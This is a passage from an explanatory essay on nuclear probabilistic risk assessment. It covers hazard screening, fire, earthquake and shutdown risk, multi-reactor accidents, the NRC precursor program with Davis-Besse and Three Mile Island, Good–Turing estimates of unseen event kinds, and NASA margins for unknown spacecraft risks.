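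Fiely and colleagues, who work for Westinghouse, argue that refining these estimates does nothing for public safety. They suggest ignoring events that would devastate a region or the planet anyway, since no change to the reactor would make much difference to the victims. They also suggest setting the cutoff at 1 percent of the plant's risk from all hazards, which would raise it to about 2×10⁻⁸, still below the meteorite total.

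Their complaint has some merit, because the same meteorite, with the same frequency, can be screened out at an old plant but not at a safer one. But the right cutoff depends on what the analysis is for. An engineer choosing between two pump designs can ignore a meteorite that destroys both, but someone quoting 2.2×10⁻⁶ as the reactor's total risk has to consider meteorites, because they could add about a third to it.

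### Storms, short records and shutdown

A correct cutoff doesn't help if the estimate below it is wrong. One common mistake is to judge hazards singly when they occur together.

Suppose a windstorm cuts a plant's outside power once in 100 years. Emergency generators almost always take over, so the chance that the windstorm leads to core damage is 1×10⁻⁵, and it contributes 1×10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency. A flood disables the generators once in 1,000 years, but outside power usually stays on, so the chance that the flood leads to core damage is 1×10⁻⁴, and it also contributes 1×10⁻⁷ per year. Both contributions are well below the screening cutoff of 1×10⁻⁶ per year.

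Now suppose that half of the floods come with such a windstorm. The plant then loses both power supplies 5×10⁻⁴ times a year. If one in ten of these losses leads to core damage, the core damage frequency is 5×10⁻⁵ per year, 250 times the sum of the two separate estimates.

EPRI's guide includes a check for combined hazards but describes it as applying to hazards that remain after individual screening. In the example, individual screening would remove both the windstorm and the flood before this check. Analysts could avoid this by checking combinations before dropping any hazards, but 68 hazards make 2,278 pairs, so they need a shortcut. A sensible one is to start with hazards that have the same cause, such as wind and flooding from one storm.

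Human errors can also share a cause. For example, one operator may be responsible for four actions and may fall ill. An analyst who treats the four errors as independent, with a probability of 0.01 each, would calculate a joint probability of 1×10⁻⁸, which is low enough to screen out almost any accident sequence. Drouin and colleagues suggest that the joint probability of the human errors in a sequence should not go below 1×10⁻⁵ without a detailed analysis of how the errors depend on each other.

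Short records cause a different mistake. Fiely and colleagues wanted to estimate the frequency of solar flares larger than any observed, and had about 400 years of sunspot records with no sign of one. A standard statistical estimate for zero events is half an event divided by the length of the record, which gives 0.5/400, or 1.25×10⁻³ per year, far too high to screen the flares out by frequency.

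The estimated frequency of core damage from larger flares is as low as 1.25×10⁻⁹ per year only because the analysis assumes that such a flare has a one-in-a-million chance of causing core damage. It uses about the same chance for moderate flares, which only cut outside power, even though it assumes that larger flares also damage instruments and controls. If that extra damage raised the chance to one in 10,000, the estimate would be 1.25×10⁻⁷ per year, about twelve times the screening cutoff. The low estimate depends on confidence in the plant's response, since 400 years without such a flare can't establish that it is rare enough to screen out.

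River records are usually shorter. Sixty years without a flood reaching the doors would give about 8×10⁻³ per year by the same formula. A hydrologist who reports 1×10⁻⁵ per year has extended a curve fitted to smaller floods, and larger floods may not follow it. EPRI also advises repeating the screening when new data or climate projections change a hazard's frequency or intensity.

Drouin and colleagues also require a separate screening judgment for each mode of operation, because a hazard that is harmless at full power may be dangerous when the reactor is shut down. Under their first qualitative ground, a hazard might be screened out at full power because it wouldn't force the reactor to shut down. But a reactor under maintenance is already shut down, and its fuel still needs cooling. A flood could disable the cooling pump while the backup is disassembled, so the exclusion at full power doesn't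 justify excluding the flood during shutdown.

An exclusion that was sound when it was made can later become invalid. For example, a plant's risk model may exclude tornadoes because barriers protect the equipment from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, that reason no longer holds until they put it back. Drouin and colleagues therefore ask analysts to recheck the original screening for each new application of the model.

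### Catalogues for buried waste

Analysts of nuclear waste repositories screen scenarios over much longer periods. They catalogue features, events and processes, such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake, or the slow corrosion of a waste container, and give a reason for every item they leave out of the model.

The NRC's rule for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, excludes items with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring. The lowest cutoff for a reactor's initiating events is also 1×10⁻⁸ per year, but a repository has to contain its waste for far longer than a reactor runs. An item at the cutoff has about one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, and about one in 100 over a million years. With a hundred such items, analysts should expect about one to occur in a million years.

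Repository teams check their catalogues partly by comparing them with those of other countries. This can reveal an item that a team forgot, unless every other team forgot it too. The comparison is weaker evidence of completeness when the teams started from each other's lists. At most, a team can reasonably claim that its catalogue covers what specialists currently know about.

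## Fires, earthquakes, floods and shutdown: scope added after accidents

The first reactor PRAs concentrated on reactors running at full power and on internal events, which are accidents that begin with a fault in the plant's own equipment, such as a pipe break. Analysts later extended the method to fires, earthquakes, storms and floods, to shut-down reactors, and to accidents in which several reactors at a site fail together. Comparing risk estimates under the old and new scopes gives a rough measure of how much risk the early totals missed.

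The figures for this comparison come from a Level 3 PRA project that the NRC's commissioners ordered in 2011. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, a Level 2 PRA goes on to the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 PRA estimates the harm to people nearby. The NRC had not sponsored a Level 3 PRA since its 1990 study of five plants. For the new project, NRC staff modeled a real site with two nearly identical reactors, as the site was in 2012. According to the NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), the draft summary that the agency released in May 2026 completes the project, after 21 earlier draft reports.

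### The cable fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the seal. The fire spread along the cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, cutting off power and controls to pumps that were otherwise in working order. The operators found other ways to keep the core covered.

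The Reactor Safety Study came out later that year and still treated fires as contributing negligibly to risk, which Lewis and colleagues doubted. Like the basement flood, a single fire can disable several pumps at once, because it can destroy their cables.

Analysts now go through a plant room by room, estimating how often a fire starts, how likely it is to damage particular cables before someone puts it out, and how likely the remaining equipment and the operators are to fail. Suppose that fires start in a cable room once in 1,000 years, and that one in twenty destroys the cables of every cooling system. Fires in this room alone would then cause core damage with a frequency of 0.001 × 0.05 = 5×10⁻⁵ per year, 500 times the frequency calculated for the pipe break.

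Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, estimated the core damage frequency from fires at 6.1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year (a year of reactor operation). The frequency from internal events was 6.5×10⁻⁵, so adding fires nearly doubled the total.

Operator errors contribute heavily to the fire risk, since a fire often leaves operators with few working systems. Damaged cables can also switch equipment on. About 10 percent of the fire risk arises when a fire starts the pumps that feed the steam generators and the operators fail to control the flow. An analyst who considered only which pumps a fire could stop would miss this scenario. Another 11 percent arises when the operators fail to stop the reactor coolant pumps within the 13 minutes the model allows after the seals lose their cooling.

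### Earthquakes, from Zion onward

The Reactor Safety Study had dismissed earthquakes too. In the early 1980s the owners of the Zion plant near Chicago and the Indian Point plant near New York commissioned PRAs that included them, using a method that analysts still use. It combines two curves. The hazard curve H(a) gives the frequency of earthquakes that shake the site harder than an acceleration *a*. The fragility curve F(a) gives the probability that a building or component fails when the shaking reaches *a*. The frequency of failure is then

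∫ F(a) |dH/da| da.

Analysts divide the shaking into bands, multiply the frequency of each band by the chance of failure within it, and add up the products. The table shows the result for earthquakes that damage the cores of both reactors at the NRC's site, from Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*. The third column is the fourth divided by the second. 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

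| Shaking | Earthquakes per reactor-critical-year | Chance of damage to both cores | Frequency of damage to both cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 g | 1.6×10⁻³ | 0.005% | 8.1×10⁻⁸ |
| 0.3–0.5 g | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 0.06% | 1.2×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5–0.7 g | 4.8×10⁻⁵ | 1.7% | 8.2×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.7–0.9 g | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 14% | 1.9×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9–1.1 g | 4.3×10⁻⁶ | 47% | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 1.1–1.5 g | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 90% | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5–2.5 g | 2.5×10⁻⁷ | 94% | 2.3×10⁻⁷ |
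| Above 2.5 g | 2.3×10⁻⁹ | 100% | 2.3×10⁻⁹ |

Most of the risk comes from the middle bands, because the plant nearly always survives weak shaking and the strongest shaking almost never happens. Earthquakes above 0.5 g make up only about 4 percent of the earthquakes in the table but account for 97 percent of the risk. An analyst who extrapolated from the plant's good performance in small earthquakes would miss almost all of this risk.

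For a single reactor, Sancaktar and colleagues estimated a core damage frequency of 1.1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year from earthquakes and 1.4×10⁻⁵ from high winds. About three quarters of the wind risk comes from straight-line winds rather than tornadoes, and most of that comes from winds below 129 miles per hour. These winds cut the plant's outside power, and core damage follows if the emergency generators then fail.

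In the 1990s the NRC had every plant owner look for vulnerabilities to fires, earthquakes, high winds, floods, and accidents on nearby transport routes or at nearby facilities. Owners completed these examinations for all the plants then operating, but finding vulnerabilities doesn't amount to fully estimating the risk from each hazard.

### Vogtle and the reactor that was already off

Early PRAs assumed a reactor at full power. A reactor that has been shut down for some time produces much less heat, so operators should have more time to deal with a fault.

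In March 1990 a truck hit a support for a power line at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and cut the outside power to a reactor that was shut down for refueling. One of its two emergency generators was out of service for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. The reactor went without cooling for more than half an hour before the operators restored power, and its water warmed up but didn't boil.

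A shutdown PRA divides an outage into stages because the water level, remaining heat and available equipment change during the outage. In the Level 3 project, the NRC found that loss of outside power was the largest contributor to shutdown risk, as at Vogtle. The next largest was draining too much water while lowering the level to "midloop," where water only partly fills the pipes connected to the reactor. So little water is then left above the fuel that it soon boils if cooling stops.

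Surprisingly, the stages that contributed most were those in which a deep pool of water covers the open reactor. Accidents develop slowly during these stages, but this is also when plants take equipment apart.

The total for shutdown was 1.3×10⁻⁵ per calendar year. If the reactor is off for a tenth of the year, that is 1.3×10⁻⁴ per year spent shut down, or twice the rate for internal events at full power. In this model, the longer time to respond doesn't make up for the missing equipment.

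The shutdown figure covers only internal events. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the limits of current methods and the project's resources. The NRC has published a framework for estimating fire risk during shutdown, so fires were left out partly for lack of money and experience. The study was meant to cover the whole site, but it omits fires and earthquakes during refueling.

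### Blayais, Fukushima and several reactors at once

Early PRAs generally relied on the flood defenses of coastal and river plants, which were built for a specified water height. In December 1999, a storm pushed water from the Gironde estuary in France over the dike at the Blayais plant. The water entered underground rooms and disabled safety pumps at two of the plant's four reactors. The storm also damaged the power grid, so the flood and the power failures had the same cause, like the combined windstorm and flood in the screening example.

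In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power at Fukushima and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted. The owner's PRAs did not cover such an accident because they were limited to internal events, and analyzing one reactor at a time would not have shown its full scale.

The NRC's site has a small flood risk by comparison. Internal floods, such as those from burst pipes, account for about 1 percent of the core damage frequency from internal events. The results have no separate entry for external floods. The project's staff modeled fires, earthquakes and high winds, and documented their reasons for screening out the other hazards in a separate volume. The small flood risk depends on the plant's location, so the result would be of little use to the owner of an estuary site.

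PRAs have usually covered one reactor at a time, though the owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had a two-reactor study in 1983. Cooper and Kuritzky credit Fukushima with the growth of interest since. They calculate the frequency of double accidents from the cut sets of a single reactor. For each cut set,

F₂ = F₁ × r × (c + q − cq).

Here F₁ is the cut set's core damage frequency at one reactor, and r is the share of its initiating events that strike both reactors. The coupling factor c is the chance that the second reactor suffers the same failure, and q is its chance of core damage for unrelated reasons. For example, a cut set might have a frequency of 1×10⁻⁶ and an initiating event that always strikes both reactors. If q is 0.0001, the frequency of the double accident is about 2×10⁻⁷ with a coupling factor of 0.2, compared with 1×10⁻¹⁰ with no coupling.

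The frequency of damage to both cores came to 1.3×10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year, about a tenth of the single-reactor total of 1.25×10⁻⁴ that Cooper and Kuritzky use. (The total was 1.5×10⁻⁴ in the earlier volume by Sancaktar and colleagues.) If accidents at the two reactors were independent, the chance of both in the same year would be about (1.25×10⁻⁴)², or 1.6×10⁻⁸, some 800 times lower than the calculated frequency.

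Earthquakes cause just over half of the accidents that damage both reactors. Based on the two sets of figures combined, roughly 60 percent of the earthquake risk at one reactor involves damage to both, compared with about 0.5 percent of the fire risk. Some of this difference exists because the staff assumed that much of the earthquake damage would match perfectly at neighboring reactors, since nobody knows how closely it would match. They call this assumption conservative but think it has little effect.

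Counting accidents that damage two reactors doesn't raise either reactor's core damage frequency, because each reactor's total already includes them. But these accidents are worse than those that damage one reactor, because there are two damaged reactors to control and radioactive material from both.

Cooper and colleagues extended the analysis to spent fuel pools, which the NRC's 1990 study had left out. As a proof of concept, they analyzed a single scenario, an earthquake of 1.1 to 1.5 g. After such an earthquake, both reactors and both pools could need the same portable pumps, water supplies and operators within a day. The combinations they selected have a total frequency of about 3×10⁻⁸ per reactor-critical-year. That total is small compared with the other figures, but it doesn't cover all accidents involving the reactors and pools together.

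### What the additions came to

The shutdown figure is per calendar year and the others are per year of operation, so adding them requires a common unit. The table assumes the reactor runs 90 percent of the year. The last two columns show the same plant with later improvements, mainly better coolant pump seals and the portable pumps and generators that American plants bought after Fukushima.

| Class of accident | 2012 plant, per calendar year | Share | Improved plant, per calendar year | Share |
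|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and internal floods, at power | 5.9×10⁻⁵ | 39% | 2.4×10⁻⁵ | 27% |
| Fires, at power | 5.5×10⁻⁵ | 37% | 4.8×10⁻⁵ | 53% |
| High winds, at power | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 8% | 4.3×10⁻⁶ | 5% |
| Earthquakes, at power | 9.9×10⁻⁶ | 7% | 7.7×10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| Internal events, shut down | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | 9% | 6.3×10⁻⁶ | 7% |
| Total | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 100% | 9.0×10⁻⁵ | 100% |

(In their text, Sancaktar and colleagues give internal events 45 percent and fires 43 percent of the risk at power. Their own frequencies imply about 43 and 40 percent.)

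A PRA with the original scope, which covered only internal events, would have captured about two fifths of the 2012 plant's calculated risk and about a quarter of the improved plant's. The share fell because the improvements cut core damage frequency from internal events by nearly 60 percent but from fires by only 13 percent.

Whether the 2012 plant meets the NRC's benchmark for core damage frequency, 1×10⁻⁴ per year, also depends on the scope. The frequency from internal events at power is 6.5×10⁻⁵, but including all the hazards modeled at power raises it to 1.5×10⁻⁴, which is above the benchmark. The plant has a much larger margin on the NRC's health objectives. Even with fires, earthquakes and winds included, the calculated risk of a fatal cancer for someone living within ten miles is about a thirtieth of the limit. A missing class of accident would have to add roughly 30 times the cancer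 risk of everything modeled at power to exceed that limit.

### Do past omissions predict more?

PRAs have left out important classes of accident before, so today's PRAs may leave out others just as important. The table gives some support to this, since the added classes together multiply the original total by about 2.5, more than the factor of two that Lewis and colleagues called significant.

Most of that increase comes from fires. Adding fires to internal events multiplies the total by 1.9, and then adding earthquakes, winds and shutdown in turn multiplies it by about 1.1 each time. Four classes at one site are far too few for a forecast, but they suggest that another omission is more likely to be about a tenth of the total than to double it. Analysts also had reason to work first on the hazards that worried them most, which would tend to leave smaller ones for later.

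This history is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. The Reactor Safety Study's team had considered fires and earthquakes, and Seabrook's analysts studied simultaneous accidents at two reactors 28 years before Fukushima. People knew about all of these hazards before they modeled them properly, so the record mainly shows that they underestimated known dangers or put off modeling them for lack of a method.

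Whether a hazard was "known" depends on how specifically one describes it, because a list can include the right type of hazard and still omit the accident that happens. An analyst in 1974 could have listed "fire" without thinking of a fire that disables several cooling systems by damaging their cables, or one that switches pumps on. Floods were a known hazard before Blayais and Fukushima, but the height of the water and how much it disabled at once were surprises.

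Deliberate pessimism in the newer models may also exaggerate what the early PRAs missed. For the improved plant, Sancaktar and colleagues assumed that the portable equipment and a backup way of running one pump would both fail in half of the fires that cut all the plant's AC power. For internal events they assumed 9 percent. They chose these values by judgment and consider the one for fires probably too high. When they assumed equipment that never fails, the fire risk fell by only 18 percent from its 2012 level, to about 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year. That is still almost twice the improved plant's figure for internal events.

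Other parts of the fire model may also be pessimistic. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners, Anderson (2026) says that decades of research have removed unnecessary conservatism from PRAs. If so, more research might lower the fire estimate further. If the figures for fires, earthquakes and winds at the 2012 plant are all three times too high, these hazards would still add 44 percent to the internal-events figure. If they are ten times too high, they would add 13 percent. The exact size of the early omission is uncertain, but only a very large error would make it negligible.

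There is also a bias in the opposite direction. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC made plant owners separate and protect their cables. The modern fire estimate describes a plant that has had decades of such corrections, so the fire risk missing from the 1975 totals may have been larger than any figure in the table.

If fires, earthquakes and winds bear the same ratio to internal events during shutdown as they do at power, adding them to the shutdown model would raise the improved plant's total core damage frequency by about 1.5×10⁻⁵ per year, to just over the NRC's benchmark of 1×10⁻⁴. The true ratio could be very different, because an outage changes both the equipment in service and the work being done around it. Anderson opposes widespread shutdown and multi-reactor PRAs for existing plants unless someone first shows that the benefits justify the cost. Her members would pay for the studies,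 but her argument is fair given the large margins to the health objectives. Those margins are less useful to an owner who wants to know whether the plant meets the core damage benchmark.

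## Accident precursors as a check on coverage

Reactors have near misses far more often than accidents, and each near miss lets analysts compare a risk model with a real event. A precursor is an event or plant condition that was part of a path to core damage but stopped short of it. Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 using PRA methods to study precursors. The NRC ordered the first such study in June 1979, ten weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its Accident Sequence Precursor program has continued since.

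### How an event gets its score

Plant owners have to report certain events to the NRC, such as the failure of a safety system. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year. It keeps those that meet at least one criterion, such as a loss of outside power, a leak of reactor coolant or the failure of a safety system. One criterion is open-ended and covers any event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85 percent of the reports. An analyst then studies the rest with a PRA model of the plant.

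In the model, the analyst marks whatever failed as failed. Everything else keeps its usual failure probability, including equipment that worked at the time, because it could have failed.

Take the pipe-break example again, with a break frequency of 0.01 per year and failure probabilities of 0.01 for the high-pressure system and 0.001 for the low-pressure system. Suppose a pipe really breaks and the high-pressure system fails, but the low-pressure system keeps the core covered. The break and the first failure have happened, so both now have a probability of 1:

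1 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.001.

This is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

If no pipe breaks, but inspectors find that the high-pressure system couldn't have worked for the past six months, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage over that time:

0.5 year × 0.01 per year × (1 − 0.01) × 0.001 ≈ 5×10⁻⁶.

A faulty condition like this counts as a precursor if the increase is at least 1×10⁻⁶. An event that shuts the reactor down has to reach either 1×10⁻⁶ or the plant's own score for a lasting loss of its normal feedwater or its condenser, whichever is higher. This rule excludes routine shutdowns, but it can also exclude dramatic events. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 cut off part of the plant's outside power and scored 6×10⁻⁶. It didn't count as a precursor because Waterford's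 threshold is 1.8×10⁻⁵.

A significant precursor is one that scores at least 1×10⁻³, so the imaginary pipe break would just qualify. The NRC's list, which runs from 1969 to mid-2024, has 57 of them. Forty-one happened before 1980 and only one after 2000. (Three Mile Island isn't on the list, because it did damage the core.)

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid

The most recent significant precursor came to light in February 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers inspecting the nozzles through which control rods enter the lid of the reactor vessel found that three had cracked and were leaking. During repairs they discovered that the leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had corroded a cavity through the lid's carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner concluded that the nozzle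 responsible had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

Later that year the owner found two more problems. After a large leak, the pumps have to draw spilled water from a sump and send it back to the core, but loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump's screen. Fibers that got through the screen with the water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

For the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), analysts modeled one year in which all three problems existed together. They raised the chance of a large break from 5×10⁻⁶ to about 0.026, using expert judgments of how big the cavity had been a year earlier and how fast it was growing. They gave the sump a 0.2 chance of failing after such a break, and the operators a 0.8 chance of failing to restore the flow. Multiplying these gives

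0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.2×10⁻³.

A medium-sized break had a probability of about 0.015. The analysts assumed that the high-pressure pumps would certainly fail once they drew water from the sump, so the core's survival depended on the operators cooling the reactor quickly, which they would fail to do 6 percent of the time. That adds 0.015 × 0.06 = 9×10⁻⁴. Including the smaller contributions and subtracting the plant's ordinary risk of 6.3×10⁻⁵ gives an increase of about 6×10⁻³, or one chance in 160.

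Before 2002, regulators and plant owners had worried mainly that a crack might run around a nozzle until the pressure shot it out of the lid. The NRC's analysts also calculated what narrower studies would have found:

| Problems included | Increase in the probability of core damage over one year |
|---|---|
| Ejection of a cracked nozzle | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Nozzle ejection and the cavity in the lid | 6×10⁻⁴ |
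| Both of these, the sump and the high-pressure pumps | 6×10⁻³ |

An analysis limited to the danger people already had in mind would have found less than one percent of the risk. Adding the cavity raises the estimate about tenfold, and adding the sump and pump problems raises it tenfold again. In a plant with a sound lid, the sump and pump problems would have added only a few millionths to the estimate.

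Part of the last increase came from new research on plants of this type, not from Davis-Besse's debris. The plant's standard model had given the sump a failure probability of 5×10⁻⁵, a figure from a 1989 study of another plant. The new research suggested much higher values, which the analysts used. Nobody had much reason to question the old figure before, because changing it a hundredfold made no difference to the results for a plant with a sound lid. With a corroded lid, the sump became the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis. Depending on the assumptions about the sump and the lid, reasonable answers ranged from about 2×10⁻³ to 3×10⁻².

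### A warning before Three Mile Island

Seven of the 57 significant precursors happened at Davis-Besse. In one of them, on September 24, 1977, a false signal closed a feedwater valve. As the reactor's pressure rose, a relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators saw the water level rising in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time.

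Eighteen months later, Three Mile Island lost its feedwater and the same kind of valve stuck open. The operators again cut back the emergency water because of a misleading water-level reading, but this reactor had been running near full power, and much of its core melted. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. One of its engineers had warned colleagues in early 1978 that operators might repeat the Davis-Besse mistake, but the company had not sent plants new instructions before the accident.

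No precursor program existed in 1977, but the event might not have drawn much attention even with a score. The NRC's list gives it 1×10⁻³, the lowest score that still counts as significant. An April 1978 event at Three Mile Island itself scored six times higher, although it involved valves on the steam side of the plant and resembled the later accident much less. The score is a model's estimate of how close the plant came to core damage. The 1977 event mattered because the operators had misunderstood what they saw, and a modeler who didn't already suspect that mistake would have had no reason to give it a high probability.

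### The dispute over the first estimate

In the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) searched about 19,400 event reports covering 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. They combined the conditional probabilities into an industry-wide frequency of severe core damage between 1.7×10⁻³ and 4.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year. The average from published PRAs at the time was about 3×10⁻⁴.

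Three events account for most of the difference. Three Mile Island counts as a full accident, with a probability of 1. On the NRC's list, the Browns Ferry fire has a score of 0.4 and a 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant in California has a score of 0.3. At Rancho Seco, a failed power supply caused both the controls and the operators to receive false readings. By these scores, the three events make up about 85 percent of the total for the period.

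The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to Minogue's *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983), the institute's reviewers thought the event trees were too crude and made too little allowance for resourceful operators. They also assumed the benefits of repairs made after the accidents, and counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from those extra years. This last part of the objection is weak, because adding reactor-years without precursors automatically lowers the frequency.

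Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) were milder critics in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*. They accepted the ranking of events but regarded the industry-wide figure as only a rough indicator of past performance, unsuitable for forecasting. They worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not outsiders. The preface to the original report had already warned that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

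After the reviews, the study's contractors lowered the range slightly, to between 1.3×10⁻³ and 3.5×10⁻³. Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, judged it "not inconsistent" with the PRAs if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out. His judgment is supported by the fact that those three events made up 85 percent of the total, and without them the range is roughly 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴.

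His reason was that repairs had made those kinds of accident much less likely. Excluding the three events makes sense for forecasting whether they will recur, but it spoils the comparison as a test of completeness. PRAs had neglected these events or modeled them badly, and an analyst who removes the surprises from the record will find that the rest agrees with the models. The repairs are also little evidence of how many other surprises remain.

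### Fewer precursors, and two that dominate

Precursors have become much rarer since the 1970s. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the program. Ten of them happened in 2024. The overall rate showed no statistically significant trend within the decade, but failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, which ties the program's record.

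Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65 percent of the decade's total precursor risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor measure of risk, because one event of this size adds more to the total than dozens of the others combined.

Hunter also reports that analysts found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences. This is some evidence that the models now cover the more common problems at American plants. It is weaker evidence that they cover rare ones, because those may not occur, even in part, within ten years.

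### What precursors can add to a model

Some precursors have exposed gaps in the list of scenarios. At Rancho Seco, the reactor lost its normal feedwater and then cooled too fast. Rapid cooling can crack a reactor vessel that is still under pressure, and Minogue thought the event arguably belonged to a class of accident that PRAs had not treated. The NRC started a research program on it.

More often, precursors reveal connections between parts that a model treats as separate. At the Kewaunee plant in 1975, resin beads from a water purifier got into a storage tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. At the Hatch plant in 1985, water from a fire-protection system in the ventilation dripped onto a control room panel. The water made a relief valve open repeatedly until it stuck. It also disabled a high-pressure pump while a backup was out of service for maintenance.

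Minogue concluded that analysts could have predicted most precursors as general accident sequences, but could not reasonably expect to foresee every actual failure behind them. He attributed much of the disagreement between PRAs and the precursor record to common-cause failures and subtle interactions. A model can include all the general sequences and still greatly underestimate their frequencies.

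The program is only partly independent of PRA, because its scores come from the same kind of model. Suppose someone leaves a watertight door open for six months at the riverside plant whose risk model leaves out floods. The open door makes no difference in the model, so the event scores zero. If floods reach the door with a frequency of 1×10⁻⁵ per year and would destroy the core when it is open, the true increase in core damage probability is nearly 5×10⁻⁶, enough for the event to count as a precursor. An analyst can add the flood to the model, but only after recognizing the danger by some other means.

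The NRC's own models have had similar gaps for years. They didn't all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, or high winds until 2020, and most still lack internal fires or floods. Analysts now judge the missing hazards separately, often using the plant owner's studies. The event reports are also incomplete. Owners don't usually report the failure of one train when a system has several, and one of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding with no event report.

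Precursor analysis can reveal a missing scenario only if part of that scenario has already happened. If an accident missing from the model has a frequency of 1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and recognizable near misses are 100 times as frequent, a fleet of 90 reactors has about a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one near miss in ten years. If near misses are only three times as frequent as the accident, the chance is under 3 percent. Accidents that need several separate failures tend to produce many near misses because the sequence can stop at any step, while a flood that disables every pump at once may produce almost none.

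### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

A record of events can still give some information about kinds of event that aren't in it. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works for any catalogue sorted into kinds, including records of AI incidents. If a catalogue has N events, and n₁ of them belong to kinds that occur only once in it, then

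probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

If analysts have 200 events, and 30 of them are the only examples of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 percent. An event picked at random from the 200 has a 30 in 200 chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to the analysts if it had happened after the other 199. The next event should have about the same chance of being new.

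This reasoning assumes that events are independent and that the frequency of each kind stays constant. Reactor events fit neither assumption very well. In 2024 the same faulty generator part produced two precursors, one at each of Susquehanna's reactors. Counting them separately makes that kind of event look repeated, although both had a single cause. Owners also repair what has failed, so familiar kinds become rarer and new ones make up a larger share of later events. Both effects make the 15 percent figure too low, as does a screening process that catches familiar kinds of trouble better than strange ones.

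The estimate also depends on how analysts group events into kinds. If they treat all fires as one kind, they will have few kinds with a single example and a reassuringly low estimate. If they distinguish fires by the room and cables involved, nearly every fire will be unique. The kinds must be narrow enough that events of the same kind would require the same change to the model.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the frequency of new kinds of precursors, not their severity. Suppose the next 74 precursors have the same scores as the 74 from 2015 to 2024, and that 11 of them, or about 15 percent, are of new kinds. If those 11 are all among the less serious events, they account for about 5 percent of the total risk. If they include the two largest, they account for almost 70 percent. A 15 percent chance that the next event is of a new kind therefore doesn't mean that the model captures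 85 percent of the risk.

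## Allowances for unknown failure modes in new spacecraft

A new spacecraft has no older copies whose near misses analysts could study. It may carry its first crew after a single test flight, so the estimated chance of losing that crew comes almost entirely from a model. Some analysts working for NASA have proposed using the record of earlier machines to estimate the risk such a model misses, and adding it to the model's total.

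Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett use the term unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk for the part of the risk that a model's estimate leaves out. A scenario is unknown if nobody identified it, and underappreciated if analysts identified it but judged it much too unlikely or too mild. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* estimates how large UU risk has been in the past and suggests a margin to cover it.

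Both fatal Space Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated scenarios. In 1986 hot gas leaked past an O-ring seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets and burned into the fuel tank. In 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam from its tank had punctured the wing during launch. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. The Shuttle's history, like that of the fires and floods neglected in early reactor PRAs, is therefore better evidence about underestimated dangers than about unknown ones.

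### The Shuttle in hindsight

After the Columbia accident, NASA built a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Shuttle. Analysts then used it to calculate the chance of losing the crew on each earlier flight, based on the design at the time and everything learned since. They estimated a 1 in 12 chance for the first flight, in 1981.

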